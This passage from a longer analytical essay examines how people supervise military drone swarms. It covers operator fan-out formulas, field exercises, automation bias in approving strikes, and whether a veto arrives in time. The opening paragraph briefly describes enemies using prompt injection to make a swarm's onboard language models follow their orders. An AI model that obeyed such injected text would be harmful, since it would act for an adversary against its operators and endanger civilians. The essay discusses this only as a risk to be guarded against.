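An operator might give an order in ordinary language, such as "Find the jammer and stay away from the school," and a language model could turn it into instructions for the robots. According to *LLM2Swarm* (2024), nobody can guarantee that a swarm using such models will behave as intended, because the models' responses are probabilistic. If the model writes the robots' control software in advance, engineers can validate it before the robots move, and *LLM2Swarm* includes a three-step procedure for this. If models run on the robots during the mission, an enemy might try prompt injection, feeding a model text that makes it follow the enemy's instructions. A faulty or captured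 robot might also mislead the others.

If an operator orders machines to stay "away from the school", even a model that works perfectly has to infer the distance. An operator who draws a zone on a map sets the distance directly. It therefore seems sensible to state goals in words, where vagueness may waste a flight, but to draw prohibitions on a map, because a vague one may get somebody killed.

An operator who states goals instead of steering the machines moves from control towards command. The operator then gives fewer orders per machine, but each order covers more choices that the operator will never see.

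### Corrections that come too early

When a single robot has a problem, leaving it alone usually makes things worse. Leaving a group alone doesn't always do so, because an order takes time to spread through the group.

Suppose five drones fly north in a line, and each copies the heading of the drone in front ten seconds later. The operator tells the leader to turn 90 degrees to the right. The leader turns at once, the second drone after ten seconds, and the last after 40. At 20 seconds, three drones are flying east and two are still flying north, so the average turn is 54 degrees. An operator who looks only at the average might conclude that the turn is too weak and add another 36 degrees. The drones then fly in three different directions before the whole group ends up 36 degrees off course. If the operator had waited another 20 seconds, all five drones would have been flying east.

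Phillip Walker and colleagues called this effect neglect benevolence. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) attributes it to the time a swarm needs to stabilise after one instruction before it is ready for the next. The paper suggests estimating the effect from the time since the last intervention, how closely the group is holding together and how accurately it is keeping its direction. A screen could use this estimate to warn the operator that the group is still responding to the last instruction.

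But the operator should wait only if the first order was right. If the operator notices at 20 seconds that the new course leads over the school, waiting for the group to settle sends the last two drones there as well, so the operator should intervene immediately and accept some disorder. However, a group still carrying out a good order can look much like one that has gone wrong, and the operator may have only seconds to tell the difference.

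### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed calculating it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring the performance back up.

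One cycle for one robot lasts NT + IT, but it occupies the operator only for IT. The operator can spend the rest of the cycle on other robots. The number of robots that fit is therefore the length of the cycle divided by the time each robot takes up:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can manage alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. After helping the first drone, the operator spends 20 seconds on each of the other six, which takes 120 seconds, and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

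This schedule works only if the drones need help in turn, each for exactly 20 seconds, and the operator notices at once and never rests. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five drones would occupy the operator for 100 of every 140 seconds, or 71 per cent, so by that standard the limit is four.

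Making drones more autonomous raises the fan-out. If the drone could manage alone for 20 minutes instead of two, the same formula would give a fan-out of 61 instead of 7. The 2018 survey adds that a highly autonomous robot loses little performance when neglected but also gains less when a person steps in. An operator may therefore keep 61 such drones working but have little influence on any of them.

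### Waiting and lost awareness

Cummings and Mitchell's main objection to the formula is that it leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for a person. They distinguish two causes. The operator may be busy with another machine, so that a queue forms, or may have lost track of the situation and not realise that the machine needs help. They write total waiting time as the sum of these delays:

WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

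Here WTQ is a wait in the queue and WTSA is a wait caused by loss of situation awareness, the usual term for a person's grasp of what is going on. Waiting then joins interaction time in the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The operator's thinking time counts as part of IT. If the drone from the example also waits 20 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4. The result is the same whether the operator was busy for those 20 seconds or looking at the wrong part of the screen.

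To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. They had to adjust the plan for unexpected events seven times in the easier half-hour session and thirteen in the harder one. Each person used one of four displays. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, and another showed it as a coloured timeline. A third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes. With the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

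Including the delays in the calculation cut fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the display. Lost awareness caused 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, and others let an aircraft fly into a danger area without redirecting it.

Fan-out fell by 36 per cent even with the fourth display, which should have helped most because the software did the routine work. The software took over the firing, but people still didn't notice everything that needed a decision.

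Unexpectedly, participants using the display with recommendations became so absorbed in resolving the busy periods it predicted that they overlooked aircraft that needed them immediately. Adding advice to the screen may therefore fail to increase fan-out, because reading and weighing the advice also takes attention.

These percentages are rough. Only three people used each display, and nobody supervised more than four aircraft, so the reductions apply to a calculated capacity, not an observed one. The formula is also circular, because the wait in the queue depends on how many machines are in it. A delay measured with four aircraft is therefore a poor guide to the delay with twenty. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Their finding about lost awareness still matters for larger groups, because the operator has more to lose track of.

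### Why a coordinating group is different

The formula suits machines that work independently, such as delivery drones, because one drone's flight to a customer has little to do with another's. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams as saying that delivery at scale will require a single person to be responsible for many drones. For that job, it is reasonable to add up the attention each drone needs.

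In a group that coordinates itself, the number of orders need not grow with the number of machines. One play can direct thirty drones as easily as three. An operator could treat seven groups of fifteen drones as seven machines, and so supervise 105 drones with the same neglect and interaction times as for seven. Researchers call this ideal "scale invariance", meaning that the operator's work stays the same whatever the size of the group.

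One operator can direct a whole group by calling plays as long as no drone needs individual attention. If each drone needed 20 seconds of attention every half hour, because it had got stuck or reported something odd, ninety drones would take up all the operator's time and leave none for calling plays. Coordination can remove the limit on how many machines obey one order, but one person can still handle only a limited number of exceptions.

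Exceptions in a coordinating group also tend to happen at the same time. If the enemy shoots down one drone, the others may exchange targets, and the operator then has several changed attacks to consider instead of one missing drone. A jammer may affect the whole group at once. The simple formula assumes that machines need help one at a time, which isn't true in these cases.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticises the older models on similar grounds. He finds them too optimistic, partly because they assume that a person interacts with one machine at a time. He also objects that their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. For example, an interaction time of 20 seconds could come from a poor drone with a skilled operator or a good drone with a slow one, and an army would need to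 fix different things in each case.

The size of a group can also change during a mission, and the operator's workload doesn't simply fall as the number of drones falls. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying across a screen. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

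When the number of drones had just fallen by two, people tended to find the clip at least as demanding as usual for that number. After a small increase, they tended to find it no more demanding than usual, and sometimes less. These after-effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but people became less accurate after an increase that large. An operator who is losing drones one or two at a time may therefore feel little relief at first, even with fewer to watch.

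Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers increase the number of drones in small steps to ease operators in, and use large changes to clear leftover strain. That may be possible when adding drones, but the enemy decides when drones are lost. The experiment also tested only one skill, in volunteers recruited online. Software can usually report a missing drone, as the researchers acknowledge, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They conclude from earlier work that the number of robots one person can manage varies with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm.

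### One person and a hundred robots

The best evidence on large groups comes from the last of OFFSET's six field exercises, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams and colleagues conclude that one human can supervise a hundred robots of different kinds.

The robots had to search a mock town, gather clues to where a high-value target was and then secure it, while simulated enemies and bombs put many of them out of action. The operator sat in a building out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town with the robots as symbols. Two people took turns as operator, and both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the headset for several hours a week. The researchers collected data from twelve shifts. Because of rain, five of the planned sessions took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots.

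The researchers used sensors to estimate the operator's workload. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used the readings to estimate mental, physical, auditory and speech workload, and the researchers combined these estimates into an overall score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

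Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 counted as overload, which is about 3 per cent. None counted as underload.

Despite that average, the operator was sometimes overloaded. On the day important visitors came, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the scores in the first 35 minutes counted as overload. The longest unbroken overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, when the radio network was failing and the operator kept trying to issue orders. In combat, a commander would care more about such periods than about the average, because the operator is most likely to miss something then.

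The researchers also had no eye tracker that worked with the headset, although supervising a swarm in virtual reality is mostly visual work. Instead, they estimated the visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, so they had to substitute many of its readings. The scores probably show when the work became harder, but the exact share of overload is less reliable.

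Both operators said that selecting individual vehicles increased their workload. One recalled being "stuck in the mud", with no attention left for higher-level tasks, when they couldn't rely on the software to allocate robots. In one session the operator had to select only the simulated drones in a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. In another, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the operator said. These accounts fit the earlier point about exceptions, since the work became hard when the vehicles stopped functioning as a group.

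IEEE Spectrum's report that one person can manage more than 100 autonomous vehicles needs some qualification. On the visitors' day, one operator deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, but the team had only 91 real vehicles that day, so at least twelve of the 103 were simulated. Fewer than 103 would have been active at any one moment, because the drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the mock enemies disabled many vehicles. For the largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, two operators divided the town between them.

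The operator also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the central software. Although the study calls the operators "swarm commanders", another team member told the operator which plays to issue, such as surveying a particular building. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists separate roles: a commander who follows events on a screen without directing the swarm; an operator who turns the plan into tactics; an engineer who monitors the network and the robots' condition; a field officer; and support staff.

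For military use, the largest omission was that nobody had to judge targets from unclear images, for example by deciding whether a man was carrying a rifle or a spade. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read the tag, software looked up its meaning, and the matching symbol appeared in the headset. The robots then "neutralised" an enemy over Bluetooth.

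Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition would produce more errors and might increase the workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would increase it. The programme had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, the network had little capacity and robots often lost contact. The study shows that a well-trained person with a support team can send about a hundred robots around a town and keep them busy. It doesn't show how many armed drones one person could supervise, because it leaves out the time needed to judge a strike.

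### Current ratios

Most military drones still need more than one person each, and armies want to lower that ratio. The Straits Times reports that even a small drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a programmed path. The newspaper also cites Russian commentators who described Ukrainian strikes on 13 March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. At six people per drone, that would require 1,800 to 2,400 people, although one crew can fly several drones one after another.

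Swarmer's usual three-drone mission has one operator, but the company says the whole crew is three people. Staffing has therefore gone down from three people per drone to one, which is a large saving but a smaller one than "one operator, three drones" suggests.

A single ratio of drones to operators would not mean much for Pasika, the Ukrainian system whose drones circle until they receive a target. The waiting drones need little attention, so one person could have many in the air, but how many they can use depends on how quickly they can identify targets. Auterion's Nemyx reduces the operator's work in another way. In the American demonstration of January 2026, the operator only had to select a target, and the software did the rest.

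The British Army's trials used a group of eight aircraft. When Dstl announced that army operators now have the system, it didn't specify how many of them are needed to direct the eight. Such announcements often omit the number of operators, although it determines whether the system saves any labour.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is still in development, and control by a single operator remains a goal. The simple formula assumes that all the machines are alike, so for a mixed fleet one can instead add up the share of the operator's time that each machine takes. The drone from the earlier example takes 20 seconds out of every 140, or 14 per cent. An uncrewed boat that needs one minute every hour takes less than 2 per cent. Six such drones and eight such boats would fill 99 per cent of the operator's time, so one person could in theory supervise fourteen machines, with no allowance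 for waiting or rest. Replacing one of the boats with a seventh drone would take more time than the operator has. A claim that one person can direct "a mixed fleet" therefore means little without the number of each type of machine.

Pilots who direct accompanying aircraft have the hardest version of the task, because they are also flying. If flying takes half their attention, an interaction that should last 20 seconds lasts 40, and the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 4. In a dogfight, flying may take all their attention for minutes, perhaps when the accompanying aircraft most need direction. A second seat, as in the Chinese J-20, is a sensible solution, but the ratio of machines to people must then count both crew members.

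## What a human approval of a strike is worth

The robots at Fort Campbell identified targets by reading printed tags. In combat, a person may have to decide from a blurred picture whether to approve a strike that the software proposes. The value of that approval depends on how many wrong strikes the person would stop, since someone who would approve every proposed strike only adds a delay.

### What goes into an approval

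In 2026 The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, published a scenario that shows how little basis a commander can have for approving a strike. At 2.47 am, a commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The recommendation has a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The commander authorises the strike, which goes well, and thinks about it for six months afterwards.

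The commander sees a conclusion and a score, but little of the evidence behind them. A score of 0.94 can be read as a 94 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has compared the model's past scores with what the targets turned out to be, in similar conditions. Even then, about six in every hundred identifications with that score would be wrong. The score also covers only the question the model answers, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and not who lives nearby.

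The commander in the scenario radios the ally's intelligence staff to check. This is sensible, but they built the case. Independent evidence would be something like a live picture from a different drone, not a second summary of the same data.

Whether ninety seconds is enough depends on what needs checking. A trained person can recognise a tank in an open field in a few seconds, but finding out whether a house is empty may take hours of watching.

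How often reviewers reject strikes also depends on the effort and blame that rejecting involves. Rejection is easy if it takes one click and the drone moves on to something else. If the reviewer has to justify it in writing, or answer for a rocket launcher that escaped and then shelled friendly troops, approving becomes easier. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may make reviewers more willing to reject. A unit's commander can probably influence reviewers in either direction by what they praise and punish.

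Doing nothing can also count as approval. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators had 30 seconds to veto a shot, so an operator who hesitated too long had in effect approved it.

Finally, a reviewer can improve only by learning about mistakes. A wrong rejection often becomes obvious when the spared launcher fires, but a wrong approval may never be discovered, because the attacking drone destroys its own camera and the witnesses live on the enemy's side of the front. A reviewer who never hears of a mistake will approve the next strike with more confidence. Secrecy makes mistakes even harder to discover. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", in which government secrecy surrounds software that is already opaque.

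### Forty drones and one reviewer

Suppose 40 armed drones are searching an area and each proposes a strike every 20 minutes on average. Together they make two proposals a minute. A reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each can clear only 1.33 a minute. After 15 minutes, 30 proposals have arrived, the reviewer has dealt with 20, and 10 are waiting. A new proposal then waits seven and a half minutes for its turn.

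After an hour, forty proposals are waiting and the delay has grown to half an hour. Unless the software refreshes the pictures, the reviewer is approving strikes on streets as they looked half an hour ago. (If each drone stops searching while it waits, the queue levels off at about 13 drones. But a third of the force is then circling with nothing to do, so the army is making fewer attacks than it planned.)

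An army can add reviewers, propose fewer strikes or spend less time reviewing each one. The 70 per cent limit on an operator's busy time, from the fan-out example, is a rough standard for comparing these options.

| Arrangement | Drones | Seconds per proposal | Share of each reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 150% |
| Two reviewers | 40 | 45 | 75% |
| Three reviewers | 40 | 45 | 50% |
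| One reviewer, fewer drones | 18 | 45 | 68% |
| One reviewer, shorter look | 40 | 21 | 70% |

Forty drones with three reviewers still need far fewer people than forty drones with a pilot each. On these numbers, an army could review every strike properly and keep most of the benefit of automation. But each reviewer would see only a third of the strikes. Three attacks close to the same clinic might each look acceptable to the person who approves it, while nobody considers their combined effect on the clinic.

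Shorter review is the option most likely to happen without anyone choosing it. The alternatives require someone to find extra reviewers or a commander to accept fewer strikes. But a reviewer who falls behind can start looking less carefully, and the log will still record a human approval for every strike.

If silence counts as consent, the reviewer doesn't need to hurry. One proposal in three, or forty an hour, goes ahead unseen, and the reviewer is on the loop for those strikes in name only.

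All of this assumes that proposals arrive evenly, but drones that search together tend to find targets at about the same time. A single enemy column could produce twenty proposals in a minute and keep one reviewer busy for a quarter of an hour.

### Reports of twenty-second checks

A review time of 21 seconds is close to one reported from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that generated lists of suspected combatants. According to The Cove's account of the reports, personnel approved recommendations after considering them for about twenty seconds and treated the system's output as equivalent to human analysis.

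The Israeli army denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its systems help human analysts without replacing them. It called the published figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also doubt that operators had only seconds to decide. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

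The twenty-second figure therefore remains a claim by anonymous witnesses that the army disputes. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the approval on the screen may not have been the most important human decision. If a commander lowers the required confidence from 0.95 to 0.90, and the scores are accurate, between 5 and 10 per cent of the newly admitted targets will be wrong. Whoever sets that threshold accepts those errors in advance for the whole list, leaving the reviewer to find them one at a time.

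### Automation bias and loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a school bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, they might not notice a school bus beside a real troop carrier.

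Better software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, because a reviewer who handles 80 proposals an hour from software that is wrong once in a hundred times will find less than one mistake an hour on average, and all the other checks will seem like wasted effort.

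People who only monitor a machine also lose the skill to do its job and the habit of following what it is doing. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. One of their examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. The loss may be slower among drone reviewers. An officer who spent years picking out vehicles in poor footage can often tell when the software has mislabelled one, but a successor who has only ever approved labels may not. The check can therefore weaken even if the software and the procedure stay the same.

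The usual military example of automation bias is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, one involving a British Tornado, and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in organisations whose practice was to default to the automatic settings. A crew member who doubted the machine would have had to go against that practice as well as what the screen showed. The accidents are therefore evidence about how armies set up such systems as much as about individual psychology.

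Rejecting good machine advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it. An approval is useful only if the reviewer can avoid both mistakes, so telling reviewers to be more suspicious of the machine isn't enough.

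### What the experiments measured

Horowitz and Kahn published one of the largest experiments on this question in 2024. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, pictures of aircraft and asked whether each one was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that testing was still going on. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

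People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

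Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though, because sometimes the advice was right. The task was also very hard, and participants got an average of 2.65 practice rounds out of five right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to listen to advice that might be better than a guess. The curve is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

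In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

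Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials with advice, and the researchers counted 516. They seem to have included nearly all of these trials. In many of the "rejections", the advice may therefore have agreed with a correct first answer, leaving the participant nothing to change.

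The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI, took the test three years later, and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the comparison group.

Both experiments probably understate the problem for someone who approves strikes. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer typically starts from the software's proposal. The advice was right only about half the time, and people would trust a system more if it were nearly always right. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, and no participant had to do the task for eight hours.

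In the experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested. That would be sensible if the description were true, but it had no connection with whether the advice was right. This should worry anyone who buys such systems, because a manufacturer's claim about testing could change how people review strikes in the same way.

### The Air Force trials

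In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, tried AI tools that companies had built within a couple of weeks.

The second trial, in July, was about choosing a weapon for a target already identified. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Not all of the ten were usable. One kind of mistake was proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

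Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A person reading one tool's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The department adds that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. At 70 per cent, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid recommendations. Nobody would review such a batch line by line, so the software would have to rank the options, and the reviewer would see only the highest-ranked ones.

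In the third trial, in September, people and tools drew up whole plans, such as how to protect a disabled ship. Henley reports in the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the best tool took under a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 per cent for people.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read them. Generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

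The figures that the Air Force announced measure how often people and tools produced good plans, but not how often people caught bad ones. Checking a plan is often easier than producing one, but people who got fewer than half of their own plans right, on unfamiliar problems and under pressure, might still miss the three bad plans in every hundred from the best tool. The organisers could have tested this by planting some bad plans and counting how many the battle managers stopped.

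The participants' trust grew during the third trial. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. An officer has to understand an incomplete plan to finish it, so finishing a plan is a better safeguard than pressing a yes-or-no button. But it takes longer, and an officer might stop doing it once the tool's plans look complete.

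Not everyone becomes more trusting. The War Zone describes an earlier DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Does opacity make review an illusion?

A more radical criticism is that even a rested, well-trained reviewer can't do the job properly. *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion* (Maoz, 2026) argues that people don't really understand the inner workings of AI and are therefore "effectively flying blind". An image-recognition model turns a picture into a label through millions of numerical steps, and nobody can read the reason for the label from those numbers as they could from an analyst's notes. If judging a recommendation requires judging the reasons for it, a reviewer can't judge one that comes from such a model.

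An essay in War on the Rocks adds that a system with a human in the loop sometimes performs worse than one without. For example, suppose the software is right about 97 targets in a hundred, and the reviewer stops two of the three wrong strikes but also rejects ten correct ones. The review raises the number of mistakes from three to eleven. Whether that is worse depends on how serious the mistakes are. If the two wrong strikes would have hit families and the ten missed targets were empty trucks, the reviewer was well worth having.

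The claim about opacity seems right for some targets and wrong for others. A reviewer who can see a tank doesn't need to know why the software classified it as a tank. But if the software has picked out a man as a suspected fighter because of patterns in his phone calls and movements, those patterns are the evidence, and a reviewer who can't follow the inference can't check it. Approving a strike from a list of suspects is therefore much closer to an illusion than approving an attack on a vehicle in view of a camera.

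Many cases lie in between. A camera can show that a vehicle is a van, but not that it carries ammunition. The reviewer needs another source for that, such as an observer who watched soldiers load the van.

Adding an explanation to the screen may not help. A review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It found that getting people to verify the output themselves worked best.

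One way to do this is to hide the software's label until the reviewer has recorded what they see, much as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. If this adds 15 seconds to each review, and the forty drones together send two proposals a minute, three reviewers would be busy 67 per cent of the time, which is still within the limit.

The Cove proposes procedures that a unit could introduce without new software. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each. Someone would flag recommendations that come from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin. A second person would have to agree to strikes with a high risk to civilians. The legal officer would ask five set questions, and the unit would keep a record of each strike for later review.

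These procedures are not equally strong. Repeating a score aloud proves that the commander heard it, but not that they questioned it. The flag "does not stop the strike" and only changes the paperwork. The legal officer's first question is the strongest check, because it asks whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. For a name on a list of suspects, there will sometimes be no such evidence, which gives the commander a reason to wait.

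Armies could also track how often reviewers reject proposals, but a reviewer who rejects one in a hundred may have excellent software or may have stopped looking. A better test is to slip in false proposals that the system can't carry out even if the reviewer approves them. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Five false proposals an hour would take less than four minutes to review and would give the reviewer something to find. Approval from a reviewer who catches eighteen out of twenty is clearly worth something, but adding a second signature won't make up for a reviewer who catches only two.

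Planted errors include only the kinds of mistake that the testers thought of. Audits of real strikes can reveal others, but they require evidence of who was hit, and an army often can't visit the site. Even so, these methods answer the general form of the opacity argument, because an army can measure how well a person and software perform together without understanding the software, if it can find out the truth afterwards.

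### The work of operators in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People then validate the targets and decide which to use scarce ammunition on. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer meaningfully assess.

The volume alone doesn't prove this. At 45 seconds each, 12,000 detections take 150 hours to check, which is 63 per cent of the weekly hours of six people working 40 hours each. That calculation leaves out sudden peaks, cases that need more than 45 seconds, and the reviewers' other work. Because Avengers works from video, the reviewers can look at the same pictures as the software, so the model's opacity matters less here than it would for a list of names. Their check isn't fully independent, though, because a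 good wooden decoy can fool both them and the software.

That last item may be the largest. Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau interviewed twelve Ukrainian drone operators serving in active combat, and Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026) summarises their findings. Most of the work was maintenance, repair and coordination. The operators used a changing mixture of state-issued, commercial and donated equipment, which they constantly had to adapt to jamming, damage and shortages. The whole system worked less well when they were exhausted and became reliable again after they rotated out and recovered.

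Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, and they mostly concern people who keep drones running, not people who approve proposals from a coordinating group. But they suggest that both sides of the argument over opacity have focused on the moment of decision and neglected the condition of the person deciding. The finding about recovery supports those who think human review can be made meaningful, because a duty roster is easier to change than a neural network. But Matveieva and Navumau add that military institutions don't systematically provide the conditions that operators' work depends on.

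Software that coordinates the drones takes over much of the flying, but the crew still has to do all the repairs. If armies use it to shrink crews, as Swarmer claims is already happening, the person who has 45 seconds to judge a strike may also have been up all night fixing the antenna.

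## Stopping or recalling a group once it is under way

An operator who has approved a strike on a lorry may want to withdraw the approval when a bus pulls up beside it. An operator who is only on the loop doesn't approve strikes, and their only job is to step in. Either operator needs a veto that reaches the machines in time to stop the strike.

### How long a veto takes

An operator's veto over an attack works only if every step succeeds. The drone has to signal that it is about to attack, and the operator has to notice the signal, judge the attack and send an order to stop. The order then has to reach every machine it concerns, and each machine has to act on it before its weapon hits.

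Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second announces an attack when it is 450 metres from the target, which leaves 15 seconds.

| Step | Seconds | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator notices the alert | 2 | 390 m |
| Operator finds the drone on the screen and looks at its picture | 5 | 240 m |
| Operator judges the target | 6 | 60 m |
| Order travels to the drone | 1 | 30 m |

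The drone has one second to turn away, and its live warhead must still come down somewhere. Six seconds is also very little time for the operator to judge the target, unless the mistake is obvious, such as targeting a school bus.

If two drones announce attacks at the same moment, the operator finishes judging the first after 13 seconds and needs another 11 to find and judge the second, which by then has hit its target nine seconds earlier. The operator needs 4 + 11*n* seconds to handle *n* simultaneous attacks, because he or she can notice all the alerts together but has to look at the pictures one by one. Three attacks take 37 seconds, so the drones would have to announce them from 1,110 metres away.

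Armies want simultaneous attacks because they give the enemy no time to scatter after the first explosion. In Auterion's January 2026 demonstration in the United States, one operator's three drones hit three targets at the same time, according to a company press release relayed by Inside Unmanned Systems in *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator authorised the lethal effects. Because the three drones arrived together, the operator probably had no time to make another decision properly after that.

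Each way of gaining time has a drawback. Drones could announce attacks earlier, but the operator would then judge a smaller and less detailed picture, and a bus would have more time to arrive afterwards. They could attack at least 11 seconds apart, but this would lose the surprise. A single button could cancel every attack, so the operator wouldn't have to send several vetoes, but the operator would still have to find the mistake. If one of ten simultaneous attacks is wrong and the operator has time to look at only one picture, the chance that it shows the mistaken attack is one in ten.

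It is also optimistic to assume that the order takes only one second to arrive. Swarmer's software reportedly lets the operator transmit to the group only once a minute, which makes the link harder for the enemy to interfere with. With that limit, most vetoes of a 15-second attack would arrive after the explosion.

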